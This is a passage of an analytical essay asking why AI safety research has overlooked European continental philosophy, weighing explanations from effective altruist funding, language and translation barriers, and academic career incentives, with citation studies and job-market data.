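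No grant in the table went to the European continent or to an identifiable continental philosopher. However, only two recipients, Bostrom's institute and Levinstein, clearly belong to either tradition. If about 80% of philosophers are analytic, two recipients chosen at random would both be analytic about 64% of the time. The fellowship would be a better test because it supported several philosophers, but Open Philanthropy's description of the grant doesn't name them.

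The table is also incomplete. Some of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are not public, and the *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) does not estimate their total. In late 2025, Transformer counted just over $205 million in grants since January 2024, while Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million. The two totals cover different periods and may use different categories, but the gap is a reason not to treat any list as complete. The table also leaves out Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, whose closing page lists its publications but not its grants.

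Levinstein seems to have had an interest in alignment and ties to the field before he received the grants. In 2017 he wrote a paper on low-impact AI with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, and in 2020 he published one with Soares in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading analytic journal. The grants may have allowed him to do more work on alignment.

### What the Global Priorities Institute wanted to know

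The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) is the clearest description of the philosophy this part of effective altruism wanted. The institute, whose staff included MacAskill, studied how people can do the most good if they give everyone's interests equal weight. The agenda's questions cover the distant future, the minds of animals and machines, AI, and the general theory of setting priorities. They include how much a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should count, which values an AI should follow, and whether people may create digital minds that want only to serve them.

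These questions suit decision theorists and analytic moral philosophers, but they don't all presuppose utilitarianism. The agenda includes the objections of Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who doubted that the value of consequences matters to ethics in the way utilitarians claim. It also cites Stefan Riedener's discussion of human extinction from a Thomist perspective. The institute said that philosophers "from a wide range of backgrounds" might have relevant expertise.

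The institute's philosophers asked whether the continued existence of humanity has value in itself, apart from the welfare of future people, and referred readers to Johann Frick and Samuel Scheffler. This question was Hans Jonas's central concern, but the bibliography of more than 20 pages doesn't include him, Heidegger, Habermas, Ellul or Dupuy.

The bibliography does include work by analytic philosophers in continental Europe, such as Metzinger's article on a moratorium and papers by Oscar Horta, François Kammerer, Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung. Their inclusion is what the split explanation predicts, and it suggests that effective altruist funding may have helped analytic Europeans find readers. But the bibliography omits Bernard Williams, as well as van de Poel, Müller and Nyholm, all of whom wrote about AI or its control. The institute's choice of questions seems to have excluded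 many analytic philosophers too.

It is harder to say whether donors caused this pattern. The institute's philosophers wrote the agenda, and they would probably have had similar interests without a grant. Donors could have chosen the institute because they already liked its questions. In that case, the money would have given analytic philosophers more time to pursue their interests without changing them.

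### How the Oxford institutes closed

Both Oxford institutes have since closed. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which had far more trouble with the university than with its donors, closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

Ough describes a long conflict between the institute and the university over administration. Staff jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account. During the pandemic, a donor offered money to expand Kulveit's forecasting of COVID-19, but the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept. Open Philanthropy, by then the institute's biggest donor, asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence, but the request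 only irritated the university.

The university also had complaints. Former staff told Ough that the institute was uncooperative and that Bostrom neglected relations with the faculty. The institute also attracted more attention and funding than the faculty that housed it. According to Bostrom, the university's stated reason for closing the institute was that the university lacked the capacity to manage it.

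The split explanation doesn't easily account for this conflict, because the faculty that closed Bostrom's institute is itself mainly analytic. An academic from another department told Ough that the faculty's philosophers didn't seem to think much of the institute. The episode also shows that donors could pay for research on AI risk but couldn't make philosophers in the same university value it.

The Global Priorities Institute was more conventional and published widely in academic journals. It closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after Bostrom's institute. It gave no reason on its website, so we can't infer from its closure that it ran out of money or lost the university's support.

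### Pressure on critics

Donors could also sustain the isolation by making people afraid to disagree with them. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two existential risk researchers, published a paper criticising the field's methods and the narrow set of values behind what they called its "techno-utopian approach". Cremer wrote that the paper had cost them friends, collaborators and mentors. Senior scholars had privately warned that criticising leading effective altruists could make it impossible to get money from donors such as Open Philanthropy, and some had tried to prevent the paper's publication.

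The two had asked more than 20 people for comments, expecting about half to be sceptical. Cremer said that the more strongly reviewers identified with effective altruism, the more negative they tended to be. She acknowledged that many reviewers had been fair and helpful, and that she didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. She wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and pay for critical research.

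Some reviewers replied that the community was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the approach Cremer and Kemp attacked either didn't exist or wasn't dominant. MacAskill said he was sorry that Cremer and Kemp had faced such pressure. He offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and asked who might write it. His reply was generous, but it couldn't fully answer Cremer's complaint, because the critics would still depend on the people they were criticising.

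Later events suggest that donors did not suppress all criticism. David Thorstad, while working at the Global Priorities Institute, published papers arguing against the likelihood of an intelligence explosion and against common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the article on AI safety's insularity. Scholars with less secure jobs may still have withheld criticism, but the number of papers they chose not to write can't be known.

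Fear of donors explains how insiders behave better than it explains why European philosophers are neglected. A professor in Paris who has never applied for an effective altruist grant risks no funding by criticising the movement. Donor pressure could keep her out of AI safety only indirectly, if insiders avoided citing her because they thought donors would dislike her views. Cremer's account includes no examples of this, and she and Kemp were themselves members of the existential risk community.

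### Whether the isolation came before the money

The Singularity Institute was founded 11 years before Oxford academics coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011, and Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety only in 2015. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on decision theory and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* came before the large grants, and neither seems to use Dupuy's work, so effective altruist money can't have caused those omissions.

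Besides Thiel, the field's early donors included James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of his gift paid for a few researchers at Bostrom's institute for three years. According to Ough, members of the institute helped found the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and LessWrong later developed from it. Martin's money therefore helped create the rationalist community's main meeting place before effective altruist donors existed.

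Ough also tells a story which shows that ignorance of European philosophy doesn't fully explain the isolation. In 1989 the 17-year-old Bostrom borrowed a book of nineteenth-century German philosophy from a library and read it in a forest clearing. It gave him such a vivid sense of what he could learn that he decided to devote his life to study. His later move to analytic philosophy and mathematics was not the result of a grant from Open Philanthropy.

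A weakness of the timing test is that a dozen researchers can't read everything, so they will overlook most of the world's philosophers. AI safety's isolation needed explaining only once the field was large enough to have specialists in many subjects, and effective altruist donors paid for much of that growth. Campos and Schiff describe how the grants supported conferences, fellowships, training programmes and new organisations, giving Open Philanthropy many ways to act on its priorities. Donors may have started with an isolated group and reproduced its habits on a larger scale.

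### Philosophers with public money

European philosophers of technology often have public funding, so they don't need effective altruist donors. The Dutch government, for example, funds a long-running research programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies that includes philosophers from Delft, Eindhoven and Twente. Not needing those donors could explain why these philosophers kept to their own questions about responsibility, design and democratic control instead of taking up superintelligence.

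Public funding is a much weaker explanation for why AI safety writers didn't read European philosophers. Most of the relevant papers are in English, and a researcher in Berkeley can download many of them for free. Her employer's donors might reward her for working on other subjects, but they would probably not object if she cited van de Poel on how to keep AI reversible. Funding could explain why she didn't read these papers only if grants influenced which subjects she studied or whom she met.

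Müller's exchange with Häggström shows that a philosopher could be heard without a salary from effective altruists, though his earlier work at Bostrom's institute may have helped. Metzinger also had a university post when he worked with the Effective Altruism Foundation.

European public money has supported people at the centre of AI safety as well as their neglected counterparts in the Netherlands. In its early years, Bostrom's institute worked on an EU-funded project on cognitive enhancement, which Ough describes as one of its main activities. It also did research connected with insurance because the insurer Amlin supplied some of its funds.

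A fair test would take philosophers in continental Europe who all wrote about the control of advanced AI, and compare those with effective altruist grants to those with public grants. If AI safety writers cited those with effective altruist grants much more often, even after allowing for earlier personal ties, the funding explanation would gain support. The Dutch programme alone can't provide this test, because its members differ from AI safety researchers in their subjects and contacts as well as their funding.

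### Selecting philosophers and sustaining a field

Donors could have ended up funding mostly analytic philosophers because they rejected continental applicants or because few continental philosophers applied. If 20 philosophers from each tradition applied, and donors funded ten analytic philosophers but only one continental philosopher, the donors or their criteria would favour analytic work. If 20 analytic philosophers but only two continental philosophers applied, and donors funded ten and one respectively, the funded group would look the same, but applicants from both traditions would have had a 50% chance of success.

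Donors could unintentionally discourage some philosophers from applying. Campos and Schiff explain that effective altruists judge a grant by comparing its results to what would have happened without it. If ten teams are already pursuing the same idea, funding an eleventh may make little difference. A Heidegger scholar may not know how to describe her work in these terms, though a decision theorist will find it easy.

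The same reasoning should sometimes favour continental philosophers. If almost nobody in AI safety reads Jonas, paying one person to study him could make more difference than adding another specialist to a crowded subject. Donors would still have to believe the work was likely to be useful. Doubts about its value, or a lack of applications, therefore probably explain their failure to fund it better than their method of comparison does.

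Funding can sustain a field's isolation from European philosophy without having caused it. In a hypothetical AI safety community of 50 people, nobody has read Jonas. Donors pay for another 950, who learn the subject from the original 50 and don't read him either. The share of members who have read Jonas stays at zero, so the money didn't cause the neglect, but it increased the number of people who shared it from 50 to 1,000. If the donors had reserved 2% of the new places for specialists in European philosophy of technology, the field would have gained 19 people who could have introduced his work to the rest.

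The available grants fit this second effect better. Levinstein had worked on AI safety's problems before, the Global Priorities Institute's agenda came from researchers with analytic interests of their own, and the field had overlooked Dupuy before the large donations began. The selection effect is less certain, because the published grants don't include rejected applications. Records from the Center for AI Safety's fellowship or Open Philanthropy's call for new courses could show who applied, who succeeded and whether their tradition made any difference.

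If continental philosophers did not apply for grants because the calls for proposals described every problem in the language of decision theory, funding would be one way the split isolated AI safety from European philosophy. If they did not apply because they had never heard of the grants, personal networks would be a better explanation. If they applied with relevant proposals but lost to equally qualified analytic philosophers, the donors' preferences would be more to blame.

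## Language and translation

Most of the famous European critics of technology wrote in German or French. The language explanation is that AI safety writers read only English and so neglect these critics. If this is the main cause, we would expect AI safety writers to draw on Europeans who publish in English as readily as on Americans, and to start drawing on the others once they are translated. We would also expect the neglect to be mainly one-way, since most European academics read English. It does seem to be, and the split explanation has trouble accounting for this, because a division between traditions should put off readers on both sides.

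### Citations in English-language journals

In *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2017) measured how often leading English-language journals cite foreign work. They examined recent issues of the twelve journals that ranked highest in a poll on a philosophy blog, a sample of 93 research articles with 3,556 citations. A coder who knew the field checked the references by hand, because many don't show that a work is a translation.

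Works first written in English received 97% of the citations, and 68 of the 93 articles cited nothing else. The cited works first written in other languages were mostly old. Of the 3,402 citations to works published since 1946, only 9 were to works first written in another language, and only one of those works dated from this century.

The researchers then did the same for journals in other languages:

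| Language of the articles | Articles | Citations of works in the same language | Citations of works in English | Citations of works in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 97% | – | 3% |
| Six other European languages | 96 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Chinese | 208 | 51% | 31% | 17% |
| Spanish | 312 | 20% | 44% | 36% |

The samples aren't perfectly comparable. The European sample consisted of whatever journals were easily available, and some of them specialised in the history of philosophy. German authors also cited mostly German works (71% of their citations), though this figure comes from only 23 articles. But no plausible correction would eliminate the difference between the English-language journals and the rest.

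Inability to read foreign languages can't fully explain this, because the researchers classified translations by their original language, so citing Foucault in English still counted as citing a foreign-language work. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that three leading journals each published about one article a year that mentioned even one of Nietzsche, Heidegger, Sartre, Foucault and Derrida. All five have been available in English for decades, so the journals' authors either didn't read them or read them and saw no reason to mention them.

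The Spanish data also suggest that habit and acquaintance matter. Spanish-language works received 31% of citations of work less than 15 years old, but only 18% of citations of work 15 to 29 years old. Reading ability is unlikely to explain this difference, since a Spanish author can read an old Spanish article as easily as a new one. Discussing a similar pattern in other languages, Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that people who write in an author's own language are more likely to belong to that author's immediate academic circle.

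The study can't separate language from tradition, because the leading English-language journals are mainly analytic and much of the foreign work they ignore is continental. But the prominence of Hegel, Nietzsche and Husserl in English-language continental journals suggests that scholars who write in English work well with philosophers in translation when their speciality requires it. The study also counts an article written in English by a Dutch philosopher as English, so it can't show whether Europeans who publish in English get a fair hearing.

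### When the books reached English

Translation works as a natural experiment, since it removes the language barrier and leaves the author's tradition as it was.

| Work | Original | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Heidegger, "The Question Concerning Technology" | 1954 | 1977 |
| Ellul, *The Technological Society* | 1954 | 1964 |
| Anders, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, volume 1 | 1956 | 2025 |
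| Jonas, *The Imperative of Responsibility* | 1979 | 1984 |
| Anders, volume 2 | 1980 | 2015 (unofficial) |
| Dupuy, *How to Think About Catastrophe* | 2002 | 2022 |

The language explanation is weakest for Jonas. His main book had been available in English for 16 years when Yudkowsky founded his institute, so nobody in AI safety ever had to wait for a translation. Yet neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda cites him. Other AI safety writers may cite him, but he is not a standard reference in the field.

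Older authors have also been accessible in English. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods point out that Kierkegaard and Nietzsche both wrote about the disappearance of humanity. Nietzsche imagined clever animals on a remote star who invented knowledge and died when the star cooled. English speakers who like to speculate about the distant future have long had easy access to this fable.

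Dupuy's book on enlightened doomsaying came out in English on 1 November 2022 as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (Dupuy, 2022), and it seems to have prompted little or no discussion on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Michigan State University Press published it in a series on violence and imitation, which were Girard's subjects, so the translation probably reached people who already knew of Dupuy. He had already explained the theory in English essays, so the translation does not mark when it first became available to English readers. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he warned that people's sense of responsibility for a threatened world might increase the arrogance that had endangered it. Corry Shores, a philosopher who teaches in Ankara, took up the theory in English in *Diabolical Diagramming*, where he read Dupuy alongside the French philosopher Gilles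 Deleuze.

The language explanation is most convincing for Anders. He studied with Husserl and Heidegger but worked as a journalist, and is known for the "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine their products doing. In *Torturing Things Until They Confess*, Schraube thinks anyone in the German-speaking countries who studies the human side of technological change will come across Anders sooner or later, but notes most of his writings are not available in English. English readers had short pieces such as his theses on the atomic age, but the first volume of his main work, *The Obsolescence of the Human* (Anders, 2025), was not published in English until late December 2025, 69 years after the original.

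Less than a year later, it is too early to say whether AI safety writers will use the book. The first responses came from outside AI safety. Political Theology published a symposium on the translation, *Günther Anders Today*, and the socialist magazine Against the Current (2026) reviewed it as the culmination of a growing series of translations. A reviewer for the conservative journal Public Discourse complained that the people driving the technological revolution have no idea where they are going. Many AI safety researchers would agree, so they would probably find the book's subject relevant.

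Anders had reached the Effective Altruism Forum before then, but indirectly. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* quoted his remark that humanity had acquired a power of annihilation once reserved for God. It was written by a Catholic priest with a background in electronic engineering, who described himself as an outsider to the forum and took the quotation from a theologian's book about the end of the world. Partial translation tends to work this way, passing on a sentence without the argument around it.

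An unofficial English translation of Anders's second volume is weak evidence against the language explanation. A user posted the full text of *The obsolescence of man* (Anders, 2015) on the anarchist website libcom, where it was free to read. But few people outside the radical left are likely to have known about it, and a translation without a publisher gets few reviews.

Translation dates are imperfect evidence because publishers tend to commission a translation when interest in an author is already rising, so later citations may reflect that interest rather than the translation. Chatbots provide a better test. For the past few years, AI safety researchers have been able to use them to translate a chapter of German into readable English within minutes. If the inability to read German had been the main obstacle, these researchers should by now be discovering untranslated authors. There is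 little sign of this, although chatbots help only readers who already have a reason to look at a particular book.

### Bostrom in German and French

Books were translated much faster in the other direction. Suhrkamp, the publisher of Adorno and Habermas, brought out *Superintelligenz* (Bostrom, 2014) in the same year as the English original. Dunod published the French translation, apparently in 2017, and later a paperback edition (Bostrom, 2024). On its page for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Dunod describes the book as an international bestseller translated into 19 languages.

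German philosophers didn't depend on the translation. Thorn, who worked at the University of Düsseldorf, reviewed the English original in English and called it "systematic and scholarly". Sebastian Rosengrün, a philosopher in Berlin, was much more critical in his German review of a collection of Bostrom's essays that Suhrkamp published in 2018. He ranked Bostrom among the most influential thinkers in the philosophy of technology and thought everyone should read him, but accused him of being a naive utilitarian who tries to quantify every moral question (Rosengrün 2020).

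Rosengrün also compared Bostrom with Jonas, a comparison that much AI safety writing omits. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. This reminded Rosengrün of Jonas's imperative to preserve genuine human life, though he noted that Jonas's imperative is categorical, while Bostrom's is only a rule of thumb. He also doubted that the posthuman future Bostrom hopes for would still contain "genuine human life" in Jonas's sense. An AI safety writer could have made the same comparison using the English editions.

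The review also shows how translation can delay and distort ideas. The essays had first appeared between 2003 and 2013, and Rosengrün remarked that English-speaking philosophers had been discussing everything in the German volume for years. One sentence was also badly mistranslated. Bostrom had written that the discovery of the atomic bomb might have ended civilisation if the bomb hadn't required a rare and expensive ingredient. In the German version, this ingredient had saved humanity from the bomb itself, which sounds grotesque after Hiroshima. Rosengrün could check the original, which was free on Bostrom's website, but most English-speaking readers of Anders can't check a translation against his German.

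In France, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia attacked the idea that a singularity is approaching in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017). The book's blurb calls Bostrom and Kurzweil "technogourous" and describes their outlook as a new millenarianism. This is limited evidence of how French philosophers received Bostrom, since Ganascia is not primarily a philosopher and a blurb is advertising.

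Language may well have kept these critics from getting an answer. Rosengrün objected, for example, that Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity is circular, because it begins with a concept of dignity broad enough to include posthumans and concludes that posthumans can have dignity. Häggström answered a similarly specific objection that Müller and Cannon raised in English. However, people rarely reply to book reviews in any language, and Müller already knew Bostrom.

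### The cost of writing in English

Europeans can avoid the problem of translation by writing in English, as Metzinger, Müller and the Dutch philosophers of technology do. AI safety researchers still neglect the Dutch group, which is hard to explain by a lack of translations. A better explanation based on language is that writing in a second language takes time, discourages people from speaking, and makes their work look worse than it is.

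In *Epistemic Challenges Faced by Non-native English Speakers in Philosophy*, Peters, Cimendereli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,615 philosophers and philosophy students, about four fifths of them non-native speakers. The non-native speakers had published 35% fewer articles in English than native speakers, after allowing for academic position, region and the importance of their native language to their careers. Even the most proficient had published 27% fewer. Non-native speakers also took about a third longer to read an article. Of the non-native speakers, 22% said that a journal had rejected their work at least once because of its English, compared with 7% of native speakers. Lack of confidence in their English had kept 65% from asking a question at an event, compared with 16% of native speakers.

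The respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves, and some may have blamed their English for rejections that had other causes. The disadvantage also varies by first language. The researchers estimate a publication gap of about 14% for native speakers of Dutch, 34% for Spanish and 47% for Chinese. A 14% gap might mean the Dutch philosophers published a few articles fewer, but it can't explain why AI safety writers overlook most of the articles those philosophers did publish.

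Style is a further obstacle. Contesi (2023) argues that influential institutions in analytic philosophy treat polished English as a sign of clear thinking, and so pay less attention to non-native speakers. He helped draw up principles to discourage philosophers from giving undue weight to an author's style. Daily Nous' *Analytic Philosophy, Inclusiveness, and the English Language* reports the complaint behind them, that leading journals expect near-perfect English and judge many papers on a quick skim. Some editors in the survey by Peters and colleagues had seen referees recommend rejecting papers for their style.

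A continental philosopher has to learn both English and the conventions of analytic writing. Daily Nous' *Levelling the Linguistic Playing Field within Academic Philosophy* (2021) includes the argument that a philosophical text's power over its reader can't be reduced to premises and conclusions. If that is right, a Heidegger scholar who rewrites her work for an English-language journal may lose part of what she wanted to say. Part of the language barrier's effect would then come from the difference in tradition.

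Timing strengthens the case that language contributed to the isolation. A German-speaking ethicist who commented on *The Hidden Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Philosophy* (Peters, Inarimori and colleagues, 2025) had the impression that ethicists in Germany began publishing more in English only 10 to 15 years earlier. If the commenter is right, AI safety acquired standard references such as *Superintelligence* while much of German ethics was still in German and neither Anders's main work nor Dupuy's book had an official English translation. Newcomers who learned the field from those references would have missed this work even after it became available in English.

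Publishing on LessWrong avoids referees, but it may require better English from non-native speakers. One respondent to the survey by Peters and colleagues wrote academic English better than informal English, and found coffee breaks and dinners harder than the conference itself. Another thought that not sharing other people's popular culture was a much bigger barrier than the language. A philosopher with these difficulties could publish a sound article on controlling AI and still feel lost among the jokes and science-fiction references at a Bay Area house party. She might then miss the chance to meet people who would cite her work.

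## University posts and career incentives

The career explanation is that philosophers write for the people who hire and promote them, and for most of AI safety's history hardly any philosophy department rewarded work on the subject. Bostrom's institute in Oxford was the main exception. Even a philosopher who writes fluent English and has friends in AI safety may therefore have good reason to write about something else. If career incentives are the main cause of the isolation, philosophers of every tradition should have stayed away until universities offered jobs, and those whose specialities the departments wanted should then have moved first.

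### How philosophers win posts

In the United States, a philosophy department usually advertises for an "area of specialisation", in which the new hire will publish, and an "area of competence", which she only needs to be able to teach. The most desirable posts are tenure-track, which give the holder about six years to earn a permanent job. The university asks senior specialists elsewhere to judge her work. This system rewards refereed articles on subjects that other philosophers recognise. A young philosopher working on AI risk in 2010 would have found few suitable jobs advertised and few senior specialists who could assess her work, and posts on LessWrong would have counted for little.

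The traditional route to a German chair is the habilitation, a qualification after the doctorate. The candidate writes another book or a set of connected articles, usually on a different subject from the doctoral thesis, and gives a lecture to the faculty. Junior professorships have offered an alternative since 2002. Permanent posts below the rank of professor are scarce, and the law has long limited most fixed-term contracts to six years before the doctorate and six after it. Many chairs have broad titles such as "practical philosophy", so a second book on Kant's ethics is a safer choice than one on superintelligence.

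In France, many applicants for university posts have already passed the *agrégation*, a competitive national examination that officially recruits schoolteachers. The written papers in philosophy are two seven-hour essays and a six-hour commentary on a text. After the doctorate, an applicant normally needs a national council of academics to declare her qualified before she can compete for a lectureship at a particular university. If she succeeds, she gets a permanent job much earlier than she would in Germany.

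The French examination rewards approaching a problem through commentary on a text, a skill that Engel associated with continental philosophy. But French analytic philosophers sit the same papers, so the examination doesn't determine which tradition a philosopher belongs to. These systems also put little pressure on people who already have permanent posts. A professor in Paris or Munich can spend 25 years writing about whatever she likes, as Metzinger did in Mainz. The career explanation is therefore much stronger for junior philosophers than for senior ones.

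### What departments advertised for

Continental philosophy was already a small part of the English-language job market before the AI boom. Leiter Reports' *Distribution of jobs by area in 2019-20* (2020) gives figures from Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, who counted 224 junior tenure-track posts in 2019–20. Continental philosophy had 7.75 of them; the number is fractional presumably because he divided posts that named several fields. Ethics and other kinds of value theory had 76.8. The traditional core of analytic philosophy (mind, language, metaphysics, epistemology and logic) had only 18.5, so purely analytic training did not guarantee work either.

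Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University, used a Claude model to search PhilJobs, the main site for philosophy jobs in English, for AI and related terms such as robotics. In *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026), he found that the share of advertisements mentioning these terms rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. He estimates that any one year's figure is uncertain by 10–15%.

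A reply, *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers*, points out that the share of job advertisements mentioning AI rose between 2023 and 2025 because there were fewer jobs overall, not because there were more in AI. If 40 out of 400 advertisements mention AI, the share is 10%, but if the total falls to 250, the same 40 make up 16%. This matters for claims about a boom in AI jobs. It matters less for incentives, because a student choosing a thesis topic has more reason to choose AI if the alternatives are disappearing, even if the number of AI jobs stays the same.

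The latest job listings show how far apart the two fields now are. PhilJobs showed 100 recent advertisements in *All active job listings* on 16 October 2026 and 100 newer ones on 30 November.

| Advertisements posted | Number | AI in the title or main specialism | Continental philosophy, phenomenology or Heidegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September – 15 October 2026 | 100 | 18 | 2 |
| 21 October – 29 November 2026 | 100 | 13 | 3 |
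| **Both** | **200** | **31** | **5** |

Only two of the 200 job advertisements mention AI safety. One department wanted a specialist in "AI Ethics or Safety", and a postdoctoral post listed "AI Safety & Governance" among its fields. Universities have begun to reward work on AI, but a candidate can meet the requirements of nearly all these posts without reading anything by Yudkowsky.

The departments also seem to have wanted particular kinds of philosopher. In *AOS for 2022-2023*, Lassiter (2023) found 54 advertisements that mentioned AI or technology, mostly for ethicists. In his later study, only about 14% of the AI advertisements also mentioned the philosophy of technology, and he concluded that hiring in AI hardly engages with historical and non-analytic traditions. The inference is loose, because the philosophy of technology includes the analytic work at Delft, and a department looking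 for an ethicist might appoint an expert on Jonas. Exceptions also exist, including a September 2024 PhilJobs advertisement for a philosopher of technology with competence in "Continental Thought, broadly construed", and a Canadian chair in "Critical AI Studies and Ethics" on the November 2026 list.

Lassiter has no data on job advertisements in other languages, so his figures can't show what German or French departments wanted. In his data, the Netherlands was one of the three main places for hiring in AI, along with the United States and Hong Kong. Dutch philosophers therefore had professional reasons to write about AI, but AI safety writers mostly overlooked them.

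### Continental thought in literature departments

In English-speaking universities, much continental thought was taught outside philosophy departments. In 1966 Girard helped organise a conference at Johns Hopkins University that introduced Derrida and Lacan to many American literary scholars. Derrida later taught at Yale alongside a group of literary critics. Judith Butler, whose doctorate is in philosophy, became a professor of rhetoric and comparative literature at Berkeley. Richard Rorty, who became known as an analytic philosopher before turning to Heidegger and Derrida, ended his career in comparative literature at Stanford, where Dupuy taught in the French department. Media scholars took up Foucault, Deleuze and the German theorist Friedrich Kittler.

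Continental philosophers still work in philosophy departments. Philosophy News' *Graduate school placements in philosophy* found that graduates of leading continental programmes mostly went straight into tenure-track or permanent posts. Some of these posts are at Catholic universities, which Blattner's history of the split describes as an early American home for Heidegger's work. In October 2026, one of the two continental jobs advertised on PhilJobs required strong knowledge of Catholic theology.

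This distribution made computer scientists unlikely to come across continental thought. A programmer curious about minds can take a course in logic or the philosophy of mind. Degrees in cognitive science commonly combine computing with psychology, linguistics and philosophy, but rarely with literature. Literary scholars also won promotion by writing books for one another. A scholar of French theory who wrote about computers had to convince a committee of critics, who were unlikely to ask whether an engineer could use her argument.

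Hubert Dreyfus was a reader of Heidegger who worked near programmers. He taught at MIT in the 1960s, when its AI laboratory was among the world's most important, and later in Berkeley's philosophy department. Many AI researchers disliked his criticism, but they knew about it. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to agree with much of it and drew on Heidegger in a 1986 book about the design of computer systems. Dreyfus's subject and plain style may have attracted readers as much as his location did, since he attacked AI by name and discussed actual programs.

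### What AI safety researchers gain by citing philosophers

AI safety researchers, for their part, have few incentives to read philosophy. In Krueger's account, researchers outside universities said they avoided academic venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Such a person would find it even harder to justify spending a month reading Heidegger.

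Company researchers may not get credit even for their own papers. OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over publications from about 2022, and a former OpenAI employee said that the possibility of being refused permission to publish influenced which projects people took on. Internal reports and forum posts rarely go to referees, who could require the writers to cite a philosopher they had overlooked.

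These incentives apply equally to all philosophers' work, because an engineer gets no more credit for citing Rawls than for citing Jonas. They help to explain why AI safety writers ignored so many analytic philosophers, including the Dutch group, but not why the philosophers they did cite were nearly all analytic. Gabriel discussed Rawls at length while working for DeepMind, presumably because he already knew Rawls's work and found it useful.

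### A review from technology assessment

Some Europeans have jobs that reward them for reading about AI catastrophe. Germany has well-established institutes for technology assessment, a field that studies the possible consequences of new technologies, often to advise governments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who wrote *AI going rogue?* (2026) with funding from the German research ministry, work at one of these institutes, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Bareis also works at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland.

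They searched two academic databases on 27 September 2024 and found 233 entries about existential risk from AI. After removing duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers in English. At least two of them read each paper, asking how it defined AI and risk, how it estimated time and probability, and which social and material conditions it took into account. They reached four main conclusions:

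- Many papers treat AI as a competitor to humans and measure its progress by its performance in games and tests.
- Many connect the loss of human control with consciousness or sentience, without explaining how a machine would acquire them.
- Estimates of dates and probabilities are very common, and give speculation an appearance of precision.
- Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, company ownership and politics on which the development of AI depends.

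The last finding is the most useful, since a forecast that ignores the supply of chips could easily get dates wrong. Bareis and colleagues mention Thorstad and Leggett among the few exceptions. Thorstad argued that physical limits would slow AI down, and Leggett compared a runaway AI to a market economy that nobody controls.

The objection about consciousness matters less. In the dispute between Müller and Häggström, for example, neither side's case depended on machines having feelings. Bareis and colleagues also conclude that policymakers shouldn't prioritize these risks. AI has advanced so far since 2024 that loss of control is now much harder to dismiss as speculation.

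The review's choice of papers limits what it can show about AI safety. It includes only peer-reviewed work, although it cites an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. One of the 81 papers applies the ideas of Romano Guardini, a German Catholic thinker, to evil machines, and few people on LessWrong would recognise it as part of their field. The search also predates *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses the economy, culture and the state at length.

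Bareis and colleagues also argue that because universities use the two databases to judge applicants and compete for funding, papers in them help their authors' careers. The critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere, and the review asks whether a system that counts citations rewards sensational claims. If it does, academics now have an incentive to write about AI catastrophe. Testing this would require comparing the citations of alarming and cautious papers on the same subject, which the review doesn't do.

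### Who moved when the jobs came

AI companies have recently hired enough philosophers to attract national news coverage, such as *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said of philosophers, "We've just hired a whole bunch of them here" (University of York, *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI*, 2026). Daily Nous (2026) lists Askell, Carlsmith, Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Gabriel, Adam Bales and Atoosa Kasirzadeh at Google DeepMind. According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, Henry Shevlin joined DeepMind in May 2026 to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparation for artificial general intelligence.

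None of the eight is known as a continental philosopher. Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters* describes Anthropic's philosophers as trained in decision theory, ethics, epistemology and the philosophy of mind. A New York Times article quoted in Daily Nous' *NYT* (2026) lists almost the same specialities in explaining who is suited to questions about AI.

These company appointments are poor evidence that jobs drew philosophers into the field, because several of the eight were already working on it. Levinstein wrote about low-impact AI in 2017, Carlsmith published his report on power-seeking AI while working for a donor, and Shevlin came from a Cambridge centre that studies AI.

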